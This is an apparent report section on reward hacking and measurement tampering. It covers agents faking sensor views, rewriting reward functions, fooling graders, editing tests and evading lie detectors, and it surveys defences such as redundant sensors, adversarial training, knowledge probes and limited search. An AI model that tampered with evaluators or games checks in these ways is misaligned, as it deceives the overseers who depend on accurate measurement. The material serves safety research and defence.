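Reward models that score each step of a solution separately can also be fooled. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which a model trained against one of them lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its solutions. Rephrasing doesn't change the mathematics, so that part of the gain came from wording. Scoring each step helps only if the judge can tell valid steps from ones that merely look valid.

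### Debate and assistance for people

Most of these results concern AI judges, and people may respond differently. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew much about. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI adviser argued for one statement instead, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

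People who read a debate were still wrong more than four times in ten. Combining several people's choices, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but letting them discuss the debate did not improve it. When researchers gave AI judges no prior opinion, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

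These participants did not have the evidence in front of them when they first chose, so the debate gave them new information as well as help in weighing it. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studies a situation closer to that of Wen and colleagues' raters. A default judgment is a court ruling against someone who never responded to a lawsuit, and a reviewer has to check whether the case meets a list of legal requirements. In a study with a sample of 204, people working with an AI assistant were more accurate and more efficient than people working alone, and more accurate than the assistant alone.

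## Agents that score predicted outcomes instead of observations

Critics and assistants help a judge make better use of an observation. Another proposal has the agent score the outcome it believes its actions will cause, whatever the sensors show. An agent that plans this way gains nothing by faking a camera image of the diamond, because it scores its own prediction that the diamond will be gone. It may still rate a bad outcome too highly, even if it predicts that outcome correctly. Researchers disagree about how easily its planner would find such outcomes.

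### Pictures taped to a lens

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simple version of the problem. An agent moves around a grid pushing diamonds and rocks, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only four squares, above and to the right of it. Its reward function, the program that calculates its reward, counts the diamonds in the goal area in the agent's latest view.

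One square on the grid adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, like a picture taped to part of a camera lens. The picture stays in view wherever the agent goes. Another square adds a fake rock. If the agent tries to add a fifth picture, they all disappear.

The grid contains one diamond, so the reward function counts one diamond if the agent does the task as intended. The agent earns more by returning to the special square until its whole view shows diamonds, then walking to the goal area. The reward function may then count up to four diamonds, even though the agent hasn't moved the real one.

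Their model writes the view as

O_t = O(S_t; Θ_t)

S_t is the state of the grid at time t, O_t is the view, and Θ_t describes how the view depends on the state. The agent can raise its reward by moving the diamond, which changes S_t, or by taping pictures to the lens, which changes Θ_t. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes Θ_t outside the range the designers intended. The definition uses a range because harmless actions, such as turning the camera, also change Θ_t.

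The camera's image has to depend on the diamond itself, not just on the state of the world as a whole. If an agent holds a photograph of a diamond in front of the camera, the image no longer depends on where the real diamond is, though it still depends on the state of the world because the camera shows whatever is in front of it. A rough test is whether the image would have been different if someone had moved the diamond a moment earlier.

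Everitt and colleagues work out what an agent has a reason to influence by drawing the variables as a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. If no chain of arrows runs from the agent's action through the lens to its reward, the agent has no reason to interfere with the lens. An ordinary agent's diagram has such a chain, so the agent may have a reason to interfere, but the diagram alone can't show that it does because an arrow marks only a possible influence.

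### Overrated states and altered reward functions

Everitt and colleagues describe input tampering as one way to game a reward function, in which the agent fools the function with misleading observations, such as pictures taped over a camera lens. An agent can also game the function while its observations are accurate, by visiting states that the function unintentionally rewards highly. In that case, the function misjudges the outcome itself.

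Terms vary between papers and even within this one, whose introduction separates reward tampering from gaming. Leike and colleagues also counted interference with observations as tampering. It is therefore better to classify a failure by what caused the error than by the term a paper uses for it.

In both varieties the reward function itself stays the same. An agent that can rewrite the function has a third option, which a different version of the grid shows:

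reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The agent's reward function starts out wrongly rewarding rocks instead of diamonds. If the agent passes a user, the user corrects the function to a = 1 for diamonds and b = −1 for rocks. But the agent can also walk over squares that switch a and b between −1 and 1. An ordinary agent does best by setting both to 1 and collecting everything. Its observations are accurate throughout, and the function scores each state according to its current settings.

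In 2007, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in which the agent uses its present reward function to score the futures it predicts. The agent then gains nothing by installing a function that gives higher rewards, because the present one still does the scoring. But an agent that expects a corrected function to change its later behaviour has a reason to prevent the correction, so in the grid it avoids the user and gathers rocks. A version that plans as if its function will never change doesn't avoid the user, and ends up gathering diamonds.

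This remedy doesn't prevent input tampering, because the current reward function can also receive a false view. Designers can test a reward function on any input, but they will find it much harder to check how every state of the world will look to the camera.

### The delusion box

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described an extreme form of input tampering called the delusion box problem, in which a highly capable agent builds a box around itself and its reward function and controls everything that reaches them. Everitt and colleagues give a more modest example, in which a self-driving car discovers a GPS receiver bug that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. They also compare the delusion box to virtual reality, which people build partly to fool themselves into feeling that they are somewhere more interesting.

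An agent that shares its observations with its reward function loses information when it fakes them. Once the agent in the grid has covered its whole view with pictures, it can't see where it is going. This weakens its motive to fake them, since it may need the information later. If the reward function has its own camera, the agent can fool it and still see. Many real evaluators are separate from the agent in this way. For example, a coding agent that edits its tests can still read the program.

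### Scoring the whole history

The taped pictures fool a reward function that looks only at the latest view. One proposed solution gives it everything the agent has seen and done:

R_t = R(O_1, A_1, ..., O_t, A_t)

Here A_t is the agent's action at time t. The history includes each visit to the special square, so it shows that the diamonds in the latest view are fake.

Everitt and colleagues state that a suitable history-based reward function exists whenever some policy reliably does the task and always picks the same action after the same history. The function can then compare the agent's history with that policy and give reward only while they match. In the grid, it would reward the agent for taking one step up, walking right and then stopping. Because it rewards the moves themselves, it doesn't need to interpret a picture.

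The condition is easy to meet in a small, fixed grid. In a world that is unknown or partly random, a reliable policy usually needs observations that reveal something about the task. The history also records only what the agent saw and did, so it could be used to detect that the agent had faked its own view, but not that a thief had replaced the camera feed before the agent arrived.

A reward function that lists the right moves in advance has little practical use, because anyone who could write the list could program the agent to follow it. Designers want a function that detects when the task is complete and leaves the agent to find an efficient way to complete it. That function has to infer from a long record when the view is unreliable, so it may make errors even when the record contains enough information. It also can't penalise an agent that has replaced it, so designers would have to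 combine it with a safeguard against changes to the reward function.

### Scoring what the agent believes

Bill Hibbard proposed a different solution in 2012, in which the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the world. An agent that plans ahead needs a predictive model, like the predictor in the guarded vault. The model usually condenses the history into a belief state, a set of numbers such as the probability that each square holds a diamond. A belief-based reward function scores these numbers, and the observations only help keep them accurate.

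Suppose the agent considers taping up four pictures of diamonds. It predicts that its view will be full of diamonds, but also that it will remember taping up the pictures. Its belief about the real diamond won't change, so the plan gets no reward. The table compares this with a reward function that counts the diamonds in the latest view. The third row adds an invented case in which the agent brings in three glass copies and knows that they are glass, but the belief-based function misclassifies that belief as "diamond".

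| Plan | Real diamonds in the goal area | Score from the latest view | Score from the agent's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the diamond to the goal area | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tape up four pictures and walk to the goal area | 0 | up to 4 | 0 |
| Bring three glass copies to the goal area | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Scoring the agent's beliefs removes the reward for fake pictures but still rewards glass. The belief contains all the information needed to reject the copies, so the whole error of 3 is due to judgement. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if the reward function can't interpret belief states accurately, the agent may be able to game it by entering states that the function misinterprets. Designers would need a reliable way to extract the information in a model's beliefs.

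Further training can change how a model represents a belief even when the belief stays the same. A model might represent 90% confidence that the diamond is in the goal area as (0.9, 0.1) before an update and as (0.1, 0.9) after it. A reward function that still treats the first number as the probability of success would then reward the opposite behaviour.

An agent that foresees updates to its predictive model may try to prevent them. An agent that plans as if the model will never change has no reason to influence it, provided that the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. In that case, the link between the world and the agent's beliefs is at least stable enough for someone to learn to interpret those beliefs.

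The belief state must also keep track of the diamond. Training a model to forecast observations encourages this only if some later observation could depend on where the diamond is. In the grid, a fifth picture clears the lens, so the diamond's position still matters after the agent has covered its view. If nothing could ever clear the lens, or if a plan permanently fed every sensor a false picture, the model might stop representing the diamond. Designers could reduce this risk by rewarding the agent only when the task is clearly complete, which gives it a reason to keep the evidence visible.

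The beliefs themselves may also be too optimistic about the plans that the agent chooses, since a wide search favours overestimates here too.

### Would an agent look for counterfeits?

In an online discussion, two commenters, here called the pessimist and the optimist, argued about an agent with this kind of mistake in its values. It has learned to value diamonds, but its values can't distinguish them from "Liemonds", which are imaginary counterfeits. Liemonds are so easy to make that the agent could score many times higher by making them instead of diamonds. The pessimist thought that the agent's planner would find them. The optimist thought that an agent that wanted diamonds would have no reason to look.

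They agreed that an agent that scores predicted outcomes wouldn't fool its own sensors. The pessimist compared it to an agent that wants a million dollars. That agent won't hack its own memory to believe it is rich, because it predicts that it still wouldn't have the money. But it might print counterfeit notes if it values them as highly as real ones.

The pessimist was imagining an agent that plans much like KataGo, by searching possible futures for the one its value network scores highest. That search would find Liemonds. If the agent considers researching either diamonds or Liemonds, it picks Liemonds because they are cheaper, and by its own values this is not a mistake.

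The optimist replied that the rest of the agent uses the planner as a tool for working out how to get diamonds, much as a person plans a route to a shop, and never to search for whatever would score highest. On this view, training has strengthened habits that led to real diamonds, such as studying geology or visiting jewellers. These habits turn up information about diamonds, and Liemonds come from a different process, so the agent won't produce them by accident.

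The optimist drew an analogy with pictures of faces. Freely adjusting pixels to raise a face classifier's score may produce meaningless noise. But if an image generator that has learned to draw faces makes 10,000 pictures, the five that score highest will probably still be faces. The optimist argued that a plan generator that has learned from good plans would work similarly. The pessimist accepted this prediction but noted that choosing the best of 10,000 is a fairly weak search, equivalent to about 13 successive choices between two options. A much stronger search could still get the generator to produce something that fools the classifier.

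Their disagreement depends largely on how many plans the agent considers and how many of those involve Liemonds. Suppose, for example, that one in every million plans the agent generates involves Liemonds, and that the agent always carries out the highest-scoring plan.

| Plans considered | Chance that at least one is a Liemond plan |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

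The optimist assumes that the agent considers only a few plans and that its habits keep the share of Liemond plans very small. The pessimist assumes that a capable agent generates and compares many plans, and that this share rises with intelligence. For example, someone who can think of opening a printing shop can also think of printing money. The pessimist also describes a person who values saving lives and decides to freeze people's heads so that a computer can simulate their minds one day. Nothing in that person's experience rewarded this idea, but it follows from combining the value with some imagination.

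Both commenters agreed that one extreme design would need a value function U that is accurate for every possible future. In this design, the agent considers every possible future h and chooses it with probability proportional to exp(U(h)/T), where T is a small number. Suppose T is 1, a diamond future has a value of 10 and a Liemond future has a value of 30. Even if there are a million diamond futures for each Liemond future, the agent is about 485 times as likely to choose Liemonds. The optimist thought that no practical agent would plan this way, while the pessimist thought that efficient approximations might, and that improving them would make bad plans easier to find as well as good ones.

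They also disagreed about what training teaches the part of the agent that suggests actions. The pessimist imagined a value network that slightly overrates blue diamonds. If training adjusts the suggested actions to raise this network's scores, the agent may learn a general attraction to blue, and may start painting diamonds when it finds a bucket of blue paint. The optimist replied that the agent can learn only from situations it reached in training, so if it never produced a Liemond, training could not have strengthened a habit of making them.

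Lyu and colleagues' experiments with flawed graders support parts of both arguments. A flaw could affect training only if the model already produced the empty answers that exploited it, which fits the optimist's view. But once the model produced them, training could reinforce those answers, as the pessimist would expect. An agent that keeps learning after release could strengthen a mistake it first made by chance.

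### Turner's argument against optimising a grader

In 2022, alignment researcher Alex Turner made a related argument against designs in which an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the designers try to make the actor want high scores. Turner argued that an actor meant to produce diamonds would want favourable evaluations instead, giving it a reason to look for plans that fool the grader.

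Turner illustrated this with a mother whose child misbehaves at school. In one version, she makes the child care about working hard. In the other, she makes the child care about doing whatever she would evaluate as hard work. At first the two children behave alike, and the first child keeps working hard. As the second child grows cleverer, though, the child notices that the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and that plans involving the teacher get slightly better evaluations. Eventually the second child finds that a strange pattern of scribbles on a blackboard makes the child's model of the mother return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine.

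Turner's argument applies even if the agent never physically tampers with the grader. If the actor's goal were a high rating from an imaginary Albert Einstein who had thought about the plan for a long time, it would still look for plans that mislead this imaginary Einstein. The argument is not an objection to giving rewards in training, because an agent may learn from rewards without making high rewards its goal. Someone whose only aim in life is to find the plan they would rate as the most fun is optimising a grader, but someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day and picks the one that sounds most fun is not.

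Turner was 95% confident that nobody would train a grader that could withstand an actor of comparable intelligence, and 90% confident of this even if the grader were somewhat smarter than the actor. Because the same difficulty arises for any goal, even a simple one such as making diamonds, Turner blamed the actor-grader design and advised against it. This advice applies to plans to reward an agent based on an honest reporter's answers about the diamond in the vault.

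It also covers agents that search through every plan for the best one. One commenter objected that an AI that did this would outcompete one that didn't. Turner replied that such a search wastes effort, since the agent has to defend its judgement against the worst plans its search can find. A reflective agent would leave whole areas unsearched, as a sensible person avoids thinking through the most persuasive possible case for joining a cult.

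Turner admitted that an agent with good values could still make serious mistakes. The hard-working child might read some popular neuroscience and ask a friend to perform brain surgery on them to cure distraction. The child would be overrating a disastrous plan, but would not have searched for a plan to overrate. The commenter pointed out that people also arrive at dangerous ideologies while honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner accepted that such ideas may be more common than the argument had assumed, but still thought it much worse to build an agent that seeks them out.

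### Replies from Byrnes and Shah

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought Turner was really objecting to simple, unchanging graders that score an enormous range of plans. A grader could instead compare each plan with a billion remembered patterns, so a few bad patterns would do little harm. He thought that people choose plans with something like a grader, a feeling that an idea is good, and that a capable AI would need one too.

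Byrnes also argued that giving an agent values directly hides the conflict. The agent's idea of a diamond may differ from the programmer's. When the agent exploits the difference, it sees what the programmer considers a loophole as a clever way to make diamonds. With a grader, the same problem arises from a difference between the programmer's idea and the grader's.

After they talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing and revised the definition. Under the new definition, an agent optimises a grader only if its main or only aim is to increase the grader's output. Byrnes later made a similar distinction between a person who does what feels like a good idea and a hedonist who plans ways to produce that feeling, and Turner had no objection. They agree that an agent can use a grader to choose among plans without aiming for high grades.

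Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, objected more broadly that any useful AI system selects its plans strongly for something, and people have to supply the information about what that should be. Using a grader risks the agent tricking it, while instilling values directly risks getting them slightly wrong. For example, the mother who wants a hard-working child might produce one who values difficult challenges, enrols in harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades.

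The agent's values have to come from training, and training needs an evaluator. If people reward an agent for showing them pictures of diamonds because they think the diamonds are real, the agent may learn to value pictures. If it learns to value pretty, transparent rocks, it may later fill the universe with quartz. On this view, Turner's proposal still needs a good evaluator. Shah also pointed out that considering only two or three plans is not enough to make an agent safe, since some process has to choose which plans it considers.

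Turner replied that small flaws do much less damage to values than to graders. Two people obsessed with diamonds, one preferring pink and the other white, would both make diamonds if they became superintelligent. But a grader that an agent optimises has to be right about every plan the agent can think of, because the agent would choose a bad plan if the grader overrated it enough. Shah agreed that values don't have to be perfect, but said that graders don't either. A grader only has to be good enough that the agent can't exploit its remaining errors, and it could examine the agent's reasoning as well as the finished plan.

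Shah also doubted that an agent with good values would be free of internal conflict. For example, an agent that runs diamond factories might find a way to save energy by allowing some impurities. It would have to decide how impure a diamond can be before it stops being a diamond, and its search for savings would keep pushing against that limit. Turner answered that this agent wants to avoid mistakes about diamonds, while an agent that optimises a grader wants to find the grader's mistakes. Shah replied that an agent that never questions its grader can't regard the grader's scores as mistakes, and one that does question it would also want to avoid the grader's mistakes.

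The argument depends on how the agent plans. Turner assumes that the agent's values guide which plans it thinks of. Byrnes assumes that some internal grader will always help choose among those plans. Shah assumes that whatever selects the plans will be under strong pressure, so any gap between it and what people want will matter.

The experiments with OpenAI's o3 bear on Shah's point. The model increasingly favoured its grading program as training went on, although nobody had set out to build an agent that cared about a grader. Developers may therefore end up with Turner's design even if they decide against it.

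## What the cases share, where they differ, and which defences fit

In nearly every case so far, a planner, a training process or an opponent selected for the evaluator's approval, and the evaluator approved a bad outcome. The table compares the cases, and its third column shows whether a better judge would have avoided the error with the same material and time.

| Case | False or missing in the observation | Would a better judge avoid the error? | Repair and result |
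|---|---|---|---|
| Altered panda photograph | Pixel changes that no camera recorded | Yes, any person would | Training on altered pictures; fewer errors, but many remain |
| Digit redrawn as another digit | Nothing, if the change is on the paper | Yes, any person would | Training on rotated and shifted digits; helped somewhat |
| Diamond stolen behind staged footage | The theft | Not from the footage | Extra sensors and trained reporters; no method holds in the worst case |
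| Diamond programs with replaced checks | The true measurements | Not from the results, but yes from the code | Probes inside a model; good here, useless on ordinary code tests |
| Program written to fit its tests | Behaviour on other inputs | Not from the results, but often from the code | Hidden tests; much less cheating while agents can't reach them |
| Robot hand in front of the ball | Depth | Not from that angle | Lines added to the scene; helped |
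| Hidden installation error | The error message | Not from the log | Modelling the user's beliefs, or a monitor with the full record; both worked in small tests |
| KataGo's surrounded loop | Nothing | Yes, an amateur would | Nine rounds of retraining; a new adversary still won 42% of games |
| Answer that says only "Solution" | Nothing | Yes, at a glance | Training on rejected fragments; an automatic search found other strings |
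| Persuasive wrong argument, three minutes to check | Nothing, but most of the passage went unread | Only with more time | Critiques and debate; helped some judges |
| Pictures taped to the lens | The real contents of the view | Not from the latest view, but yes from the history | Scoring the agent's beliefs; a proposal |
| Glass copies that an agent values as diamonds | Nothing | Yes | Considering fewer plans; disputed |

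False observations and unrecoverable errors don't always occur together. People still recognised the panda in the altered photograph. The raters with three minutes were given the complete passage but didn't have enough time to read it.

The third column is the better guide to choosing a fix. Developers mostly retrained the evaluator when a better judge would have avoided the error, and attackers then found inputs that the training had missed. When no judge could have avoided the error, developers mostly changed what the evaluator received.

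### Which error the analogy describes

The standard adversarial example changes the input, as tampering does, but the resulting error is one of judgement. A classifier that always agreed with people would label the altered panda image correctly. It would still be fooled by staged footage of a diamond, because people who watch the footage are fooled too.

Tramèr and colleagues start from a broad definition, in which an adversarial example is any input x* for which f(x*) ≠ O(x*). Here f is the classifier and O is an oracle that gives each picture its true label, in practice the label people would give it. When faint noise makes an empty stand score as a diamond, f outputs "diamond" and O outputs "empty", so the picture is an adversarial example. For staged footage, both output "diamond", so the footage is not one. It becomes one only if the oracle labels the vault instead of the picture, and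 then no training on pictures could make the classifier match the oracle.

Invariance-based examples, in which the object changes but the label doesn't, are much closer to a planner exploiting its value model. The glass copy in the vault is one such example. Tramèr and colleagues limit how far an attacker may change a picture, because otherwise the attack is trivial, since an attacker could just find an unaltered 3 that the classifier already mistakes for an 8. A planner has no such limit, so it can pick whichever outcome its value model overrates most instead of starting from a real diamond and altering it slightly.

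The Go positions are the closest match. The adversary reached them through legal moves, and KataGo received them accurately, but its value head still rated them wrongly. But an opponent searched for KataGo's mistakes, whereas a planner searches for mistakes in its own agent's values. A game of Go also ends with a result that corrects the value head, while an agent that fills a vault with glass may never get such a result.

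The analogy with classifiers is therefore a reason to expect that learned value models will have exploitable mistakes, since researchers have had trouble hardening classifiers for ten years. It is little evidence of how easily an AI system could fake a camera feed, which depends on the cameras, the building and the system's control over both.

### Adding sensors

Extra sensors help against false observations as long as enough of them keep reporting correctly. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) works out how many are enough for a simple kind of system. The paper is concerned with attacks on systems such as plants, power grids and water networks. In one real attack, in Queensland in 2000, someone broke into the controllers of a sewage system and flooded a park, a river and the grounds of a hotel.

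They describe the system's state as a list of numbers x and the readings as a list y, with one entry per sensor:

x(t+1) = A x(t)

y(t) = C x(t) + e(t)

A determines how the state changes from one moment to the next, C determines what the sensors read in each state, and e is what the attacker adds to those readings. e is zero for sensors the attacker doesn't control and can be any number for the rest. The attacker controls at most q sensors, always the same ones, and nobody else knows which.

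Fawzi and colleagues proved that when an attacker controls q sensors, the true state can be recovered if and only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors. Suppose q is 2 and only four cameras can tell a full pedestal from an empty one. If the diamond is gone, the attacker can make cameras 1 and 2 show it. If the diamond is there, the attacker can make cameras 3 and 4 show an empty pedestal. The four readings are the same in both situations, so no method can tell them apart. With a fifth camera on the pedestal, the correct readings would always be in the majority.

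The number of false sensors that a system can tolerate is thus always below half. For almost all choices of A and C it reaches the highest possible value, which for p sensors is

⌈p/2 − 1⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Five cameras can tolerate ⌈1.5⌉ = 2 false ones. A sixth camera doesn't raise the number, and a seventh raises it to 3.

"Almost all" excludes some camera arrangements that are common in real buildings. If only two of the five cameras point at the pedestal, a missing diamond changes only two readings, and the system can't tolerate even one camera giving a false reading. A corridor camera counts only if the theft shows up on it later.

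To find the true state, Fawzi and colleagues' method looks for the explanation that requires the fewest false sensors. If two cameras show the diamond and three show an empty pedestal, "gone" requires two false cameras and "there" requires three, so the method answers "gone". An attacker who controls three of the five cameras can therefore choose the answer. With many sensors this search can take impractically long, so they also give a faster version that works under stricter conditions.

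Several of their assumptions fail for the vault. Someone has to know A and C, but the vault's owner doesn't understand what the planned actions will do. The limit on q depends on how hard it is for an attacker to take over each sensor, and an AI system that runs the whole building may be able to take over all five cameras at once. Real readings are also noisy. *Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) shows that, to tolerate two false sensors out of five under noise, the system must remain trackable from any single sensor, and even then the estimate has some error, though it is bounded.

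Detecting tampering takes fewer intact sensors than correcting it. If all five cameras watch the pedestal and the attacker fakes four, the fifth still shows something different. Nobody can tell from the footage alone which feeds are real, but someone can go and check the pedestal. Roger and colleagues rely on such mismatches when they train a detector on failed attempts at tampering.

These defences do not directly help when the evaluator misjudges an outcome. Five working cameras pointed at a glass copy of a diamond would all show it accurately, but an evaluator that mistakes glass for diamond would still get it wrong. Extra sensors reduce the error due to missing information, not the error due to poor judgement. A different kind of sensor can help indirectly by making the judgement easier. Given a hardness measurement, even a poor evaluator might tell glass from diamond. In Go, extra sensors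 would add nothing because the program already receives the whole board.

### Training on the bad cases

Adversarial training, which means training an evaluator on inputs that fooled it, requires correct labels for those inputs. These labels are usually available for misjudged outcomes. A person can label the altered panda image, the end of a game settles who won, and an answer that says only "Solution" is wrong whatever the question.

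For models that score text, the labels can even exist in advance. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, hardened reward models and models that rank search results. People had already preferred one answer to another, so an edited version of the rejected answer should never outscore the preferred one. Likewise, misspelling words or inserting an unrelated sentence should never raise a text's score. Training against one kind of edit often failed to protect against others, but training against a combination gave strong protection and also improved ordinary scoring. Language models trained with the hardened reward models did less reward hacking. The tests allowed attacks up to 512 rounds of edits, because shorter attacks made the models look safer than they were.

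Other methods examine a reward model's internal activations. *HARVE* (2026) compares the activations for good answers with those for matching hacked answers, finds the patterns that mark the hacks, and removes them from the weights that produce the final score. It needs only a small set of labelled pairs and no further training. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), one model searches for weaknesses in a fixed reward model while an "Auditor" learns to detect the exploits. An Auditor trained in one area also helped suppress exploits in others. This is encouraging because the Go programs' repairs did not carry over reliably even between variations of one attack.

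This approach fails on staged footage. Suppose 100 recordings appear to show the diamond, but 10 are fakes that nobody can tell from the rest. People who label the recordings by watching them will mark all 100 as safe, so training makes the evaluator worse by pushing its score for such footage towards 1.00, when 0.90 would be right.

Opening the vault after each recording would fix the labels, but the evaluator would still give all 100 recordings the same score, so it could not separate the fakes. Roger and colleagues make a similar point about methods that stop a model from relying on a false clue by showing it more of the known exceptions. Their setting has no known exceptions. Operators can stage and label some tampering themselves, but only the kinds that people can think of.

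### Better judges

A more capable judge can remove the part of an error that comes from misjudging what it observes. Critics and debate also help by pointing out flaws visible in those observations, but the judge still can't find a flaw that its observations don't reveal.

In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by secretly modifying AI agents. In each of six conditions they changed one component, for example by using a weaker model or adding an unauthorised instruction to the prompt. Of the three evaluators, simple rules accepted 88.6% of the modified agents' answers, a small language model accepted 89.3%, and GPT-5-nano accepted 94.1%.

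The rise is less alarming than it sounds, because GPT-5-nano also accepted more answers from the untouched agents (99.7%, against 97.6% for the rules), and many of the modified agents' answers were correct. It judged answers better than the rules did, but the answers mostly didn't reveal the modification. When the researchers asked it to flag answers that seemed to come from a modified system, it flagged 54.0% of those from untouched agents and 52.6% of those from agents with altered prompts.

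Su and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to every judge of this kind. Let ε be the average difference between the untouched and modified systems' answers on the test questions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. After N answers, a test's chance of flagging the modified system can exceed its chance of flagging the untouched one by at most N × ε. If ε is 0.0001 and N is 500, that is 5 percentage points. If ε is 0, the test is no more likely to flag the modified system than the untouched one, however many answers the judge reads. Likewise, if footage exactly matches an ordinary quiet night, no one watching it can tell it from footage of a real one.

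Such a system can still be dangerous. One altered prompt contained a harmful instruction that took effect only when a particular word appeared. On the ordinary test questions, the agent made exactly the same decisions with the altered prompt as with the original. On 58 questions containing the word, 81% of its answers with the altered prompt were harmful.

A different kind of observation did catch all six modifications. Su and colleagues recorded a digital fingerprint of each component and compared it with the fingerprint of the component actually running. This check missed a harmful instruction hidden in a part of the system that nobody had fingerprinted, and it flagged a harmless rewording of the prompt.

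### Reading the model's knowledge

When the AI system has information revealing a theft that the evaluator missed, developers can try to extract it. This is the only defence here aimed directly at the hardest version of the vault case, in which every sensor is fooled. It works only if the system represents what happened and developers can find that representation.

*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* treats the task as one case of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, and argues that it is more likely to be solvable than the general problem. Roger and colleagues give two reasons to expect this. Failed tampering may leave evidence, and the measurements on a faked success may agree for a different reason than on a real one. Both reasons depend on measurements detailed enough to contain inconsistencies, such as a video rather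 than a single yes or no.

Asking a capable model whether the diamond is there worked on some of their datasets. They doubt it would work where the model understands more than people do, because a model that learned from human writing may answer with what people would believe.

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) detects what a model knows without requiring the evaluator to know the truth beforehand. It compares the model's internal response to the correct option with its response to wrong ones, much as an interrogator watches for a reaction to a detail that only the culprit would recognise. However, researchers have optimised a model's internal numbers until detectors of this type caught nothing, while the harmful behaviour remained.

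For misjudged outcomes, this defence works only if the model's internal representation of the outcome is more accurate than the evaluator's judgement. A model that writes a persuasive wrong argument may still represent the right answer internally. An agent that sincerely values glass as if it were diamond has no hidden disapproval to find. Nobody has shown that KataGo's network represents the danger to its loop.

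Roger and colleagues describe the limits of even perfect tampering detection. It would suit a power plant, where the likely failures, such as hacked electricity meters, are concrete and show up within days. It wouldn't catch an AI system that avoids doing good research on AI safety if people can't tell good intermediate work from bad, because they would approve the bad work even with accurate measurements.

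### Limiting the search

The remaining defence is to optimise less hard against the evaluator. It works against both errors, because a wide search finds fake footage and overrated glass in the same way.

Some designs limit the search by choosing at random among good plans instead of taking the best. Suppose an agent draws plans from a source of ordinary behaviour in which one plan in a million fools the evaluator, and picks at random from the top-scoring 1%. Even if every fooling plan lands in that 1%, the chance of picking one is 0.000001 / 0.01, or one in 10,000. An agent that took the best of 10 million plans from the same source would almost certainly pick one that fools the evaluator.

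This defence lowers performance, since the agent passes over the best honest plans too. The guarantee also weakens with repeated use. After 10,000 choices, the chance that the agent has picked at least one fooling plan is up to 63%. The guarantee also doesn't cover a thief who acts independently of the agent.

For this reason, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates imitating people as less risky than learning from a reward model, though imitation reaches only about human performance. The 2023 report gave a 20% chance that researchers would make AI systems robust before transformative AI arrives, a 45% chance that they would do so afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It therefore favoured methods that stay safe even when the checking models have exploitable flaws.

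| Defence | Staged or missing evidence | Misjudged outcome |
|---|---|---|
| More sensors | Corrects the error while fewer than half are false | No help, unless a new sensor makes the judgement easier |
| Training on bad cases | Teaches the average rate of fakes at best | Works on the kinds of case that someone has found |
| Better judges and critics | No help without new evidence | Works within the judge's time and ability |
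| Reading the model's knowledge | Works if the model represents the fake and hasn't learned to evade detection | Works only if the model knows better than its evaluator |
| Limiting the search | Reduces fakes by the agent itself, not by outsiders | Reduces the error, at a cost in performance |

### Whether the distinction holds

All of this assumes that observation and judgement are separate, which is open to doubt. No evaluator has direct access to an outcome. A camera turns light into pixels, a network turns pixels into internal numbers, and human eyes and brains do something comparable. Every error could then count as a false representation somewhere along this chain, and the point where observation ends and judgement begins looks arbitrary. In the rounded-digits example, the same wrong answer counts as a misjudgement if the classifier did the rounding and as an incomplete observation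 if the camera did.

Developers choose where to draw the boundary between observation and judgement, but the repair doesn't depend on that choice. In both versions, the rounding step erases the faint strokes of the 4 and no later step can recover them, so the remedy is to replace the rounding step. Once developers have decided what counts as the observation, whether a better judge could recover from the error is a matter of fact, and the limit that Su and colleagues proved shows that sometimes no judge could. A practical boundary separates the parts that developers can retrain with labelled examples from the parts they have to rebuild or guard. The objection still partly applies to human evaluators, because every new tool they receive moves the boundary.

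Measurement tampering can overlap with specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal without its purpose. Roger and colleagues concede that the label can depend on how the reward was written down. An agent that fakes footage of a diamond in a vault has gamed the specification if the written reward is "+1 if a diamond appears to be in the vault", but has tampered with the reward if it is "+1 if a diamond is in the vault". They reserve "measurement tampering" for cases in which several measurements are reliable enough that they wouldn't all fail together by chance. For example, if three independent checks each fail 1% of the time, all three fail together about once in a million. This criterion is hard to apply to code, because a program that misunderstands the task can pass several weak tests at once.

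Sorting failures by what reached the evaluator avoids the problem, since the footage was false under either wording. It also separates failures that other lists group together. NIST, the US standards agency, relays a list of ways models have cheated on evaluations that includes both changing the tests or scoring code and finding existing answers. Restoring the original tests would not stop models from copying answers, but blocking the source of those answers can help. When Scale AI blocked access to a site that hosts many benchmarks, models' performance fell by about 15%.
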